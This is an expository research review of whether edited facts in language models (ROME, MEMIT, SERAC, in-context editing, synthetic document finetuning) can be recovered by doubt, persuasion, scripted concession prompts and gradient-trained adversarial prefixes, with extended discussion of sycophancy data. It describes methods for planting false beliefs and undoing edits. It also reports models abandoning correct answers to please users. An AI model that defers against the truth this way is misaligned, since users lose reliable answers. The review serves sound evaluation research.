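# Recovering pre-edit facts from language models by doubt, persuasion and adversarial questioning

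## What an edit changes and what it means to get the old answer back

Model editing is the practice of changing what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact, or a batch of facts, while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Developers want it because retraining is too expensive to repeat for each correction. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Meta's LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and over $2.4 million. A corrective edit fixes an error, updates an outdated fact or removes private information. A malicious edit uses the same tools to plant a falsehood in a model that other people will use. After either kind of edit, the earlier answer may be gone, or a user may be able to get it back just by talking to the model.

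Suppose a model answers that a certain footballer was a quarterback, and someone edits it to answer midfielder (the pair of answers comes from *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, by Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). The edited model answers midfielder until a user asks "are you sure?", then apologises and answers quarterback. The old fact may have survived the edit. But the model may also have changed its answer only because the user objected (deference), it may have guessed quarterback from a short list of positions, or the edit may not have worked properly in the first place.

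### Facts and edits

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here s is the player, r is "plays in the position of" and o is quarterback. An edit is a request (s, r, o → o*) to replace the original answer o with a new answer o*, keeping the same subject and relation. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a corrective edit, (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever → Jakub Pachocki).

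Editing the triple changes less than a person would mean by "changing the fact". Meng and colleagues note that their editor changes associations in only one direction. A model stores "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A question about the footballer's league or team-mates may draw on information that the edit didn't change.

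Reversion is when an edited model gives the old answer, o, again for any reason. Recovery is reversion that comes from the model's own stored knowledge rather than from a hint in the prompt or a lucky guess. Experimenters observe only reversion, so they have to argue that it counts as recovery.

### Four families of editor

Locate-then-edit methods change selected weight matrices. The founding example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues. To locate facts, they ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise over the subject's name so that the answer failed, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. Among the states that mattered most were some in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where the feed-forward blocks did most of the work. ROME treats a weight matrix W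 in one such block as a lookup table from keys (vectors that stand for subjects) to values (vectors that carry what the model retrieves about them). It computes a key k* by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name, optimises a value v* until the model outputs o*, and writes the pair in:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between v* and what the matrix returned before. The update makes Ŵk* = v* exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT spreads such updates over several layers and handles many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds a projection meant to keep the update from changing knowledge that should be preserved. The objective used to optimise v* favours a high probability for o* and a stable general picture of the subject. It has no term for erasing o from the rest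 of the network, so experiments are needed to find out whether o survives there.

In-context editing changes no weights. The editor adds the new fact to the prompt and relies on the model to answer from that text, so deleting the text undoes the edit. In the simplest version, which Huang and colleagues tested, the prompt just states the fact. The IKE method adds worked examples. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) used 16 examples per edit, chosen for their similarity to the edit.

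External-memory editors also leave the weights unchanged, but they add a mechanism that decides when an edit applies. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which combines a list of edits, a classifier that estimates whether a question falls within the scope of any of them, and a small second model that answers when the classifier's score is at least 0.5. Below that, the base model answers as before. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues) makes this decision inside the network, at one layer. It stores the layer's activation for an edited input as a key with a radius around it. When a new input's activation falls within that radius, a learned value replaces the layer's usual output.

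Both of these keep the original answer available by construction, so its return shows only that the switch failed to apply the edit, which happens easily. When Ma and colleagues tested SERAC on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta, it gave the new answer to every direct prompt but for only 1.4% of the same facts recast as fill-in-the-blank questions. Baser and colleagues study only editors that change weights, because with the others there is no question about what the weights still hold.

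Synthetic document finetuning adds the new fact through further training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including background and consequences. A language model then plans types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposes ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and finetune the target model on the mixture, much as in its original training. For the footballer, the documents would be match reports, biographies and team sheets that all assume the player is a midfielder, whereas ROME works from a single sentence.

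Besides these four methods, some researchers simply finetune on the new answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists meta-learning editors such as MEND, in which an auxiliary network learns to predict the weight change.

### The usual test of success

Researchers usually check an edit by prompting the model directly for the fact and scoring whether it gives the new answer. Many of the prompts come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, which has 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object taken from other triples with the same relation, so an edit can change a player's position from quarterback to midfielder but not to a city. Each record also has two paraphrased prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers the edit should not change.

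The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering task, and studies differ in which of its answers they use as the "new" one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the annotated correct answer as the target. The original answer is then whatever the model gave before the edit, so a reversion may be a return to an error. Ma and colleagues install an alternative answer and treat the annotated one as the original, so a reversion is a return to the annotated answer.

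The scoring needs as much care as the data. Under Meng and colleagues' efficacy score, an edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original (P[o*] > P[o]), so a model can pass even when its most likely reply is neither of these. Later studies often score the words themselves but use teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct preceding tokens already in place.

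Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such habits inflate the scores of editing methods. Earlier work had reported about 96% success. Average success was 38.5% when edited models had to write their own answers to ordinary questions and stop by themselves, with a judge model grading the result. The drop was not uniform, since ROME still reached 83.6% on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B-chat.

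This problem also affects studies of reversion. If an edit passed only because the tester supplied half the answer, the model may never have told a user "midfielder", so a later "quarterback" would not show that it had reverted. Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, looking for the new answer in the first sentence of freely generated text. Knowledge Neurons, an older editor, succeeded on 2.3% of direct prompts. After its edits, the original answer appeared in 32.8% of replies to paraphrases. Hardly any of that can be reversion, since most of the edits had failed.

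Even genuine success on a direct prompt is weak evidence that an edit will hold when the question takes another form. Gu and colleagues show an edited model that gives the new answer, "DC Universe", to an open question but picks the old one, "New Gods", when offered both as options.

### What can happen when someone asks again

Back to the footballer. The edit has passed a fair test, and the user asks "are you sure?". There are four possible outcomes:

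1. The new answer holds: midfielder.
2. The original answer returns: quarterback.
3. A third answer appears: goalkeeper, say.
4. The model refuses, or settles on no answer.

Studies differ in how they count replies that don't clearly give either the old or the new answer, and this changes the rates they report. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user chatting with Llama-2-7B-chat about 50 facts edited with MEMIT. The model went back to the original answer in 38% of the dialogues, and in another 22% it rejected the new answer without returning to the original. The reversion rate is therefore 38%, but the new answer failed to last in 60% of the dialogues. Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous replies. For events after the model's training data ends, they also exclude refusals, which made up about half of the unedited model's replies and 20% of the finetuned model's.

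One reply can also fall under two outcomes. Ma and colleagues search each reply separately for the new answer (o*) and the original (o), and when looking for o they ignore whatever follows phrases such as "instead of". For in-context editing on fill-in-the-blank questions from CounterFact, they found o* in 97.8% of replies and o in 16.8%. These add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have contained both.

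### Whether the model knew the original answer

CounterFact lists an original answer for every record, but a given model may never have produced that answer. For example, *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) includes an edit meant to change Barbara Legrand's football position from midfielder to defender. Before the edit, the model answered that she was a French actress, not a football player. If a challenge later led the edited model to answer "midfielder", that would not be a return to its pre-edit answer.

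Unedited models often fail to give CounterFact's original answers. By Ma and colleagues' measure, the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat produced only 31.8% of them when prompted directly, and 57.0% when the prompt began with an instruction and demonstrations. Part of the gap arises because a bare sentence stem has many reasonable continuations, and demonstrations show what kind of word belongs there. Baser and colleagues, who used a judge model to grade the replies, got 21.7% from GPT-2 XL, 33.0% from GPT-J and 52.8% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

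Sometimes the unedited model already favours the new answer. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, before any edit, gave CounterFact's false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. On three other common datasets, Huang and colleagues found that unedited Llama-2-7B already gave between 37% and 61% of the answers the edits were supposed to install.

A reversion rate can be too low or too high if it doesn't account for which facts the model could produce before the edit. For example, a challenge might bring back the original answer for 20% of all edits. If only facts the model could produce beforehand can come back, that is 63% of the known facts on the direct-prompt measure, or 35% on the measure with demonstrations, so the plain rate understates recovery. But if the challenge names the old answer, the model can repeat it from the user's message even for facts it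 never knew, and the plain rate then overstates recovery.

Baser and colleagues count a success when the edited model's top prediction matches the unedited model's, regardless of the dataset's answer. This measures whether the earlier behaviour returns, whether or not it was correct. Gu and colleagues ask the unedited model a question, have it write a passage on the subject, then give it the passage and ask again. They keep only the facts on which the answer stays the same. This test is fairly easy to pass because the passage supports the answer, but it does remove facts on which the model can't stay consistent for two rounds.

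### What the questioner can touch

An ordinary user can interact with the model only through chat text. That is enough to ask "Are you sure?" or to run the four-turn debate used by Slocum and colleagues, in which a second model tries to argue the edited model out of the implanted fact.

A developer who calls a model from a program often controls the whole prompt, including the system message (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and the earlier turns. Slocum and colleagues used this control to tell the model that it had just been finetuned on something false. One of the doubt prompts of Ma and colleagues also scripts the model's side of the conversation. A user objects and names the original answer, the model's scripted reply agrees and apologises, and then the question is repeated. A model that then answers "quarterback" is partly just continuing a text in which it has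 already agreed with the user.

Both of these count as black-box access, since the questioner sends text and reads replies without seeing weights or activations. With open weights, the questioner can also read activations, compute gradients, and feed the network vectors that correspond to no text. Baser and colleagues train a prefix of 16 such vectors to bring original answers back, and also search for a 16-token piece of text that has the same effect. Anyone who controls the prompt can paste in the text, but finding it took gradients from an edited model and a list of original answers to train on.

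## When a changed answer is evidence of a remembered fact

When an edited model goes back to "quarterback" after a user asks "are you sure?", it is natural to think that the old fact was there all along. Ma and colleagues reasoned this way when they found that long passages about related facts brought back more original answers. They concluded that the old memories were "not erased but suppressed". That may be right, but the reply alone doesn't establish it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

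1. Before the edit, the model answered quarterback.
2. After the edit, it answered midfielder until someone challenged it.
3. After the challenge, it answered quarterback.
4. Nothing in the conversation supplied that answer.
5. A model that had never stored the fact, or had lost it, would rarely have answered quarterback after the same challenge.
6. Therefore the edited model still stores the fact.

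An experimenter can check the first four steps by testing the model and reading the transcript. Step 5 is harder to check because it concerns a model the experimenter usually doesn't have.

### Other ways to arrive at the old answer

Deference explains why a model drops the new answer, "midfielder". On an open question, it doesn't explain why the model then says "quarterback", since it could just as well say "goalkeeper". Deference alone explains a return to the old answer only when there is a single alternative, as in a yes-or-no question or a choice between two options. In that format, dropping the new answer means giving the old one, so the test can't distinguish deference from memory.

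If the user's message contains the original answer, the model can echo it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in unedited models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. They took 40 multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had answered wrongly, and replied "I think you are wrong are you sure?" The model then gave the right answer 12.1% of the time. When the message also named the right option, the figure rose to 77.8%. If these had been edited facts, a researcher might have counted the whole increase as recovered memories.

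The model may also reach the original answer by guessing. Even if it has lost the player's position, it may still retain the fact that he played American football, and quarterback is the best-known position in that game. The more common the original answer is among facts of its type, the weaker the evidence that the model remembered it. Guessing heavily affects the results of experiments that collect several guesses per fact, which are covered later.

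Another possibility is that the edit damaged the model more broadly and made it unstable on many questions. Human checkers found obvious fabrications in 78% of Ma and colleagues' dialogues with the edited Llama-2-7B-chat, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China. Unedited models of that size also invent things, so the edits may not account for all of these fabrications. Broad damage should change answers about unedited facts and produce various wrong answers about edited ones, so it doesn't explain well why a model would keep returning to one particular old answer. Damage can also hide a remembered fact by making the model too incoherent to state it.

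Finally, the model might work the answer out. If it still associates the player with touchdown passes, it can infer "quarterback" even if the edit destroyed the direct association between the player and the position. That still counts as recovery, but it doesn't show that the direct association survived.

### How often unedited models change their answers

Researchers usually call deference in language models sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, and linked it to training on human preferences, which tend to favour agreeable answers. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, which gives a model a classification task and then challenges its answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The ten models tested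 changed 46% of their answers on average across seven tasks.

Newer models differ too much for a single rate of changed answers to describe them all. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral vignettes, each with two possible verdicts. They ran each conversation with and without the user's objection and compared how often the verdict changed. A mild objection that named no verdict raised the rate of changed verdicts by 21.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 4.7 for GPT-5 mini. When the user instead asserted the opposite verdict, the rate rose by 38.1 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.1 for Haiku. The models' rankings under the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A researcher therefore can't use a leading challenge to estimate how a model will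 respond to a neutral one.

Models also give up correct answers when nobody expresses disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had each model write an argument for a wrong option, then showed it that argument in a new session after it had answered correctly. Models abandoned their correct answers at rates from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Persuasive content alone can evidently make a model abandon a known fact, which matters for any experiment that argues with an edited model.

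How often a model changes its answer depends a lot on how sure it was to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions 50 or 100 times to measure how consistently they answered, then offered a new, wrong option and asked whether the model wanted to switch. GPT-5.4 switched between 5.5% and 16.6% of the time, depending on the subject, on questions where it had always given the same answer, and between 16.3% and 29.9% of the time on questions where its answers had varied. The difference was far larger for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where it switched 7.0% of the time in the first group and 77.2% in the second.

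De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a changed answer as a threshold event. A model prefers the true answer a to a false one b by a margin

S = log P(a) − log P(b),

and it switches when the user's message shifts the balance by more than S. Applied to an edited fact, the margin is log P(o*) − log P(o). An edit that leaves the new answer at a probability of 0.50 and the original at 0.25 has a margin of 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.001, the margin is 6.9. A mild challenge could overturn the weak edit and leave the strong one standing, so a reversion rate partly measures how firmly the editor installed the new answer.

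De Marez and colleagues found that, across 56 open models, messages endorsing a false answer made models change their answers in 17% to 55% of cases. Social cues that endorsed no answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor, did so in under 1%. That low figure doesn't apply to "are you sure?", because the social cues didn't dispute anything.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with repeated suggestions, using a "stick-or-switch" method. A model first chooses between the correct answer to a medical question and one wrong answer. Each later turn offers another wrong answer and asks whether the model wants to stick or switch. On one set of licensing-exam questions, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 90.5% of the time when it saw all the options at once, and it chose and kept the correct answer through every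 turn 89.8% of the time. For Qwen-3 32B the figures were 70.2% and 5.9%. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, repeatedly challenged reasoning models and concluded that greater reasoning ability does not guarantee consistent answers either.

Models sometimes change their answers without being challenged. In the simulated medical conversations of *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Mistral-7B changed its leading diagnosis 59.8% of the time when the patient followed up without disagreeing. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations containing a verdict that the model rarely gave. In nine of ten models, such verdicts moved back toward the usual one by 32.5 to 76.8 points, almost regardless of what the user said. The same could happen in experiments on edited models that script the new answer into the conversation. If the model seldom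 gives that answer unaided, a return to the original may only show that the edit was weak.

A changed answer can also be a correction. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to most kinds of polite challenge by redoing the calculation, and it usually ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it changed correct answers more often than wrong ones. With a fact such as a player's position, there is no calculation to inspect, so the transcript rarely shows whether the model corrected itself or deferred to the user.

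### A design that separates the explanations

An experimenter can separate these explanations by testing three kinds of fact with the same three challenges. The facts are edited facts that the model used to know, unedited control facts that it knows, and facts that it never knew. One challenge is neutral, one names the original answer, and one names a wrong third answer ("wasn't he a goalkeeper?"). For a never-known fact, the "original" is the true answer listed in the dataset, and the experimenter installs a false answer so that the conversation starts from the same point as it does for an edited fact.

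The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Edited fact, neutral challenge | Edited fact, message names a wrong third answer | Known and unedited fact, neutral challenge | Never-known fact, neutral challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memory survives | Original answer often returns | Original still appears in some replies | Model mostly keeps its answer | True answer stays rare |
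| Deference | Model drops the new answer, replacements vary | Model adopts the third answer | Model drops correct answers about as often | Model drops the installed answer, replacements vary |
| Echo | Original stays rare | Model adopts the third answer | Model keeps its answer | True answer stays rare |
| Guessing | Common answers appear | Common answers compete with the named one | Model keeps its answer | Common answers appear just as often |
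| General damage | Answers scatter | Answers scatter | Model changes more answers than before the edit | Answers scatter |

Several explanations may hold at once. A model can drop "midfielder" out of deference and then either recall "quarterback" or guess. The never-known facts separate these two cases, because the model defers in the same way but has no memory to draw on.

When a model accepts a message that names the original answer, this alone is weak evidence of memory, because deference and echo predict the same result. It is more useful to compare how often the model accepts that message with how often it accepts one that names a wrong third answer. The stick-or-switch study made this comparison on unedited models by offering a model that had chosen "none of the above" either the correct answer or another wrong one. Across three sets of medical questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 89% to 93%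 of the correct suggestions and 4% to 21% of the wrong ones. Qwen-3 32B accepted about half of each, which the study calls "blind switching". An edited model that accepts "quarterback" much more readily than "goalkeeper" likewise shows some ability to recognise the original answer. The never-known facts are still needed, because a model may find the true answer more plausible even if it never learned the fact.

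The details of the procedure can distort all these comparisons. To decide which facts a model knows, De Marez and colleagues ask each question 20 times and keep it if at least one free-form answer is right. A stricter threshold would suit edited facts better, since one success in 20 may be luck. A model that fails all 20 times may still know the fact, because its chance of answering correctly on any one attempt could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Gupta and colleagues sample 20 replies to every challenge, because a model that abandons its answer in a fifth of its replies looks steady if the tester takes only the most likely one. They also found that moving a formatting instruction from the challenge to the original question cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers from 54.7% to 42.8%. The wording and layout should therefore be identical across all nine combinations.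 Each combination also needs a control in which the tester repeats the question without a challenge.

### Recovery as a difference

With these comparisons in place, recovery has a measurable definition:

Recovery = P(o | neutral challenge, model that once knew the fact) − P(o | neutral challenge, comparable model that never knew it)

Both models have undergone the same edit. In an invented example, the original answer returns for 30% of facts in the first model and appears for 8% in the comparison model, so recovery is 22 percentage points. Subtracting the 8% removes lucky guesses, including those a model makes after dropping its answer only because it was challenged. To measure the effect of the challenge itself, the experimenter also has to subtract the original answers that return after simply repeating the question.

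The ideal comparison model would have the same architecture and training, but with the fact left out of its data. Retraining a large model is impractical, but an experimenter could finetune one copy of a model on invented biographies, leave another copy without them, and edit both. An easier substitute is to use facts that the same model never learned, matched by relation and by how common the true answer is.

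That substitute may overstate recovery. Ma and colleagues suggest that facts a model remembers poorly may resist editing less. If so, edits would hold more firmly for facts the model never knew, and the model would drop the new answer less often. It would then make fewer guesses, so the comparison rate would be too low. Matching the facts on the margin between the new answer and its nearest competitor would reduce the problem, as would reporting how often the original answer appears among the replies that changed.

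### How much one reply should count

Recovery is an average over many facts. To judge a single reply, one can divide the probability of that reply if the memory survives by its probability if the memory is gone. Multiplying the prior odds that the memory survives by this likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the challenge, there is a 50% chance that the memory survives. If it does, a neutral challenge makes the model give the original answer 40% of the time and some other replacement 20% of the time. If the memory is gone, the model still drops the new answer 45% of the time out of deference, but its replacements are spread evenly over 50 plausible answers, including the original, so it gives the original only 0.9% of the time.

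| What the tester learns | Probability if the memory survives | Probability if it is gone | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model changed its answer, to something unspecified | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 57% |
| It gave the original answer | 40% | 0.9% | 44 | 98% |
| It gave some other replacement | 20% | 44.1% | 0.45 | 31% |

A changed answer alone barely affects the estimated probability that the model still remembers the original fact. Tests like Huang and colleagues', which count how often the model says it stands by its answer, provide only this weak evidence. A return to the specific original answer, when nobody has mentioned it, is strong evidence and would raise even a sceptic's estimate from 10% to 83%. A change to some other wrong answer is evidence against a surviving memory, although many studies would include it in the same "flip rate".

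A return to the original answer is stronger evidence when that answer is hard to guess. If a third of the replacement answers from a model with no memory of the player are "quarterback", it gives that answer 15% of the time overall. The likelihood ratio then falls from 44 to 2.7, and the updated chance that the model remembers the fact falls from 98% to 73%. Naming the original answer in the challenge weakens the evidence further. If the model would then accept it 80% of the time with the memory and 70% without, the ratio is 1.1 and the chance rises only from 50% to 53%.

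Repeating the question doesn't settle whether a model remembers the original answer or is guessing it. A model that usually guesses quarterback may give that answer ten times out of ten, so ten replies about one player can provide little more evidence than one. It is much harder to explain the results as a guessing habit if the model returns to the original answers for many different facts, and those answers are rare and varied.

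## Experiments with fixed messages of doubt

The simplest way to challenge an edited model is to send it the same objection about every fact, changing only the names. This is easy to run on thousands of edits and tests every editing method with the same wording, but the results depend heavily on how the experimenters phrased one or two sentences.

Ma and colleagues tested fixed messages of doubt separately from their live conversations. They edited one fact at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, using the first 2,000 test records of CounterFact and of zsRE. Then they sent the edited model two scripted objections.

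### The two objections

One of their examples is an edit that changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, a large dictionary of Persian, to Russian. Both prompts begin by stating this new answer, and then a user objects.

In the doubt-only prompt, the user writes "No, It can't be, This contradicts my understanding", adds that the answer is clearly something else, and tells the model to rethink and give the correct one. The prompt doesn't mention Persian. Only the concession prompt also scripts the model's reply. In it, the user is "pretty sure" that the language is Persian, and the model agrees and apologises before the question is asked again.

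The doubt-only prompt is neutral but much more forceful than "are you sure?". A model that follows the instruction has to drop "Russian" whether or not it retains any other answer. The rate at which the new answer disappears therefore mostly measures instruction-following, and the useful information is in the answer that replaces it. After the concession prompt, a model can write "Persian" just by continuing the text, even about a dictionary that was not in its training data.

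As elsewhere in the study, one reply can count both as keeping the new answer and as a reversion.

### What happened to the edits

The table shows the results for the editors that worked well on direct prompts. The last three rows come from an additional test on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, using MQuAKE-T, a dataset of real facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023.

| Model and dataset | Editor | New answer, direct prompt | New answer, after objections | Original answer, after objections |
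|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, CounterFact | ROME | 99.9% | 16.9% | 40.7% |
| | MEMIT | 99.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% |
| | SERAC | 100.0% | 9.0% | 40.8% |
| | IKE (in-context) | 99.7% | 1.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, CounterFact | ROME | 99.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| | MEMIT | 85.8% | 58.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, zsRE | ROME | 95.9% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| | MEMIT | 92.5% | 47.3% | 35.2% |
| | SERAC | 97.7% | 20.0% | 46.3% |
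| | IKE (in-context) | 98.5% | 7.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-J, MQuAKE-T | ROME | 100.0% | 46.3% | 32.3% |
| | MEMIT | 100.0% | 42.7% | 34.8% |
| | IKE (in-context) | 94.8% | 2.1% | 26.6% |

Rephrasing the question weakened the edits far less than objecting to the answer. On CounterFact's paraphrased prompts, the 7B model edited with ROME still gave the new answer 74.7% of the time, and the original appeared in only 2.2% of replies. The weakness is not limited to locate-then-edit methods. Ma and colleagues also finetuned the 7B model on the new answers, and one version of this finetuning produced the new answer 100.0% of the time on direct prompts but only 7.1% of the time after the objections, when the original answer appeared in 42.7% of replies.

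In-context editing held up best on most of the other prompts in the study but did worst here. The new fact is only a statement in the prompt, and the objection is a later statement in the same prompt that contradicts it. As Ma and colleagues point out, a user can put any knowledge into the prompt. In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so we can't use its 49.3% reversion rate to judge whether editing erases anything.

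GPT-J never went through the training on human preferences that researchers associate with sycophancy, yet in the GPT-J rows ROME's edits fell from 100.0% to 46.3%. The drop therefore didn't come from a habit of pleasing users learned in that training. More probably, GPT-J was continuing a text in which somebody had just called the answer wrong. These edits also brought the model up to date, so the problem isn't confined to planted falsehoods.

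After ROME edits, the 13B Llama model gave the new answer much more often than the 7B model (44.8% against 16.9%), but it also returned to the original answer slightly more often (42.9% against 40.7%). MEMIT shows the same pattern. If few replies contained both answers, about 42% of the 7B model's replies after ROME edits contained neither, compared with 12% of the 13B model's. The larger model would then have given the new answer more often because it gave fewer third answers, not because it reverted less.

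### Which prompt brought the original answer back

Ma and colleagues report one reversion rate for the two prompts together and don't explain how they combined them. The rate is presumably a plain average, with half the replies coming from each prompt. If so, a model that always repeated "Persian" after the concession prompt and never produced it after the doubt-only prompt would score 50%.

The study's 17 reversion rates for these objections, across models, datasets and editors, are all below 50%, so the concession prompt alone could account for every reversion. A rate above 50% would have proved that the doubt-only prompt brought back some original answers. The highest rate, for in-context editing on CounterFact, fits this explanation closely. The new answer appeared in 1.3% of replies and the original in 49.3%, so at least 49.4% contained neither. This split would result if the concession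 prompt almost always produced the original answer and the doubt-only prompt almost always produced something else.

Knowledge Neurons, the older editor, serves as an accidental control because its edits mostly failed. The model had hardly changed, yet the original answer still appeared in 49.1% of replies to the objections. The rate for ROME was lower, at 40.7%. By this comparison, ROME suppressed the original answer in some cases where a failed edit would not have.

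At least some of the "reverted" answers on zsRE probably came from the user's message rather than the model's memory. Before any editing, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer to 20.9% of zsRE's direct questions. After edits and objections, the original answer appeared in 35.2% to 47.4% of replies, depending on the editor. Direct questions may understate what the model knows. If demonstrations helped as much on zsRE as they did on CounterFact, the share would rise to about 37%. Provided that every known fact came back every time, that would be enough to explain the rates for MEMIT and just about enough for ROME, but not for SERAC or in-context editing.

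The obvious remedy is to score the prompts separately, and Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, did so on 120 CounterFact edits. They were testing an editor of their own that is meant to resist such prompts, and they borrowed the two doubt measures from Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*. They label the measures I and II. If the numbering follows the order in the original experiment, with the doubt-only prompt first, the new answer survived as follows:

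| Editor | GPT-2 XL, doubt-only | GPT-2 XL, concession | Llama-2-7B, doubt-only | Llama-2-7B, concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 17% | 3% | 1% | 66% |
| ROME | 36% | 7% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 3% | 12% | 54% |
| IKE (in-context) | 6% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

As one would expect, GPT-2 XL loses more new answers when the script names the original answer and concedes the point than when the model is told that the answer is something else. Llama-2-7B does the reverse, nearly always dropping the new answer when told that the answer is something else but often keeping it after this scripted apology. The two prompts evidently work in different ways, which a single average hides.

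The finetuning row suggests that the word "keeps" can be misleading. Finetuned Llama-2-7B gave the new answer to 45% of direct prompts and 66% of concession prompts. It is more likely that the model copied the new answer from the opening of the concession prompt than that the challenge strengthened the edit. Echo can inflate the score for the new answer as well as for the original.

Cao and colleagues don't report how often the original answer returned, but their figures can be compared with the earlier ones. Averaging their two columns for Llama-2-7B gives 22% for ROME, 33% for MEMIT and 2.5% for in-context editing. Ma and colleagues found 16.9%, 24.2% and 1.3%. The three methods rank in the same order and the percentages are similar, which gives some support to the idea that the earlier study took a plain average.

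If the reported reversion rate is the average for the two prompts, ROME's 40.7% means that their rates add up to 81.4%. If 41% of replies to the concession prompt kept the new answer, as in the later study, and no reply contained both answers, then at most 59% of those replies gave the original. That leaves at least 22.4% for the doubt-only prompt. The same calculation gives minimums of 21.8% for MEMIT and 3.6% for in-context editing.

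These figures are rough because they combine two laboratories' runs, and some replies to the concession prompt may well have contained both answers, which would lower the figures, possibly to zero. Still, they suggest that models edited with ROME or MEMIT returned to the original answer fairly often when the prompt had not mentioned it, while almost all of the rate for in-context editing came from models repeating the answer the prompt had given.

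Another result from Ma and colleagues points the same way. They put the question after a long encyclopedia passage about the subject, with the original answer blanked out, and raised no objection. The model gave the original answer in 26.3% of replies after ROME edits and 14.5% after MEMIT edits. It could not have copied the answer from the passage, but it may have inferred it from other clues there rather than recalled the edited association. The passage about the dictionary, for example, mentions Tehran University Press, which points to "Persian".

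These results don't measure recovery as the previous section defined it, because the study gives no separate rate for the doubt-only prompt, doesn't separate out facts the model never knew, and has no unedited control facts. Ma and colleagues show the unedited model keeping its answer under doubt, but only in one conversation, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. The scripted objections therefore show at most that, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, edits that look nearly perfect on direct prompts rarely survive contradiction.

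### Ten rounds of "your answer is wrong"

Huang and colleagues built a larger test into HalluEditBench, their benchmark for edits that correct a model's mistakes. They asked three chat models factual questions and sampled about 2,000 of each model's wrong answers for editing. Unlike in CounterFact, the original answer is therefore always one the model gave. For example, Llama3-8B first gave Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit installs the correct answer, El Cerro del Aripo.

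After the edit, the tester asks the question again and then objects, "Your answer to the original question is wrong." In the same message, the tester asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point and requires a "Yes" or "No". The tester repeats this for up to ten rounds. The robustness score for a round is the percentage of facts for which the model's answer is "Yes".

The base model mattered as much as the editing method. On Llama2-7B, the scores of all seven methods dropped sharply over the rounds. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B (version 0.3), the scores of ROME and MEMIT stayed relatively high and almost level. GRACE and the simplest form of in-context editing, which both leave the weights unchanged, did poorly, even though they were initially the best of the seven at correcting the errors. LoRA, a finetuning method that changes the model's effective weights by training small added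 matrices, was also weak, so changing the weights didn't guarantee a robust edit.

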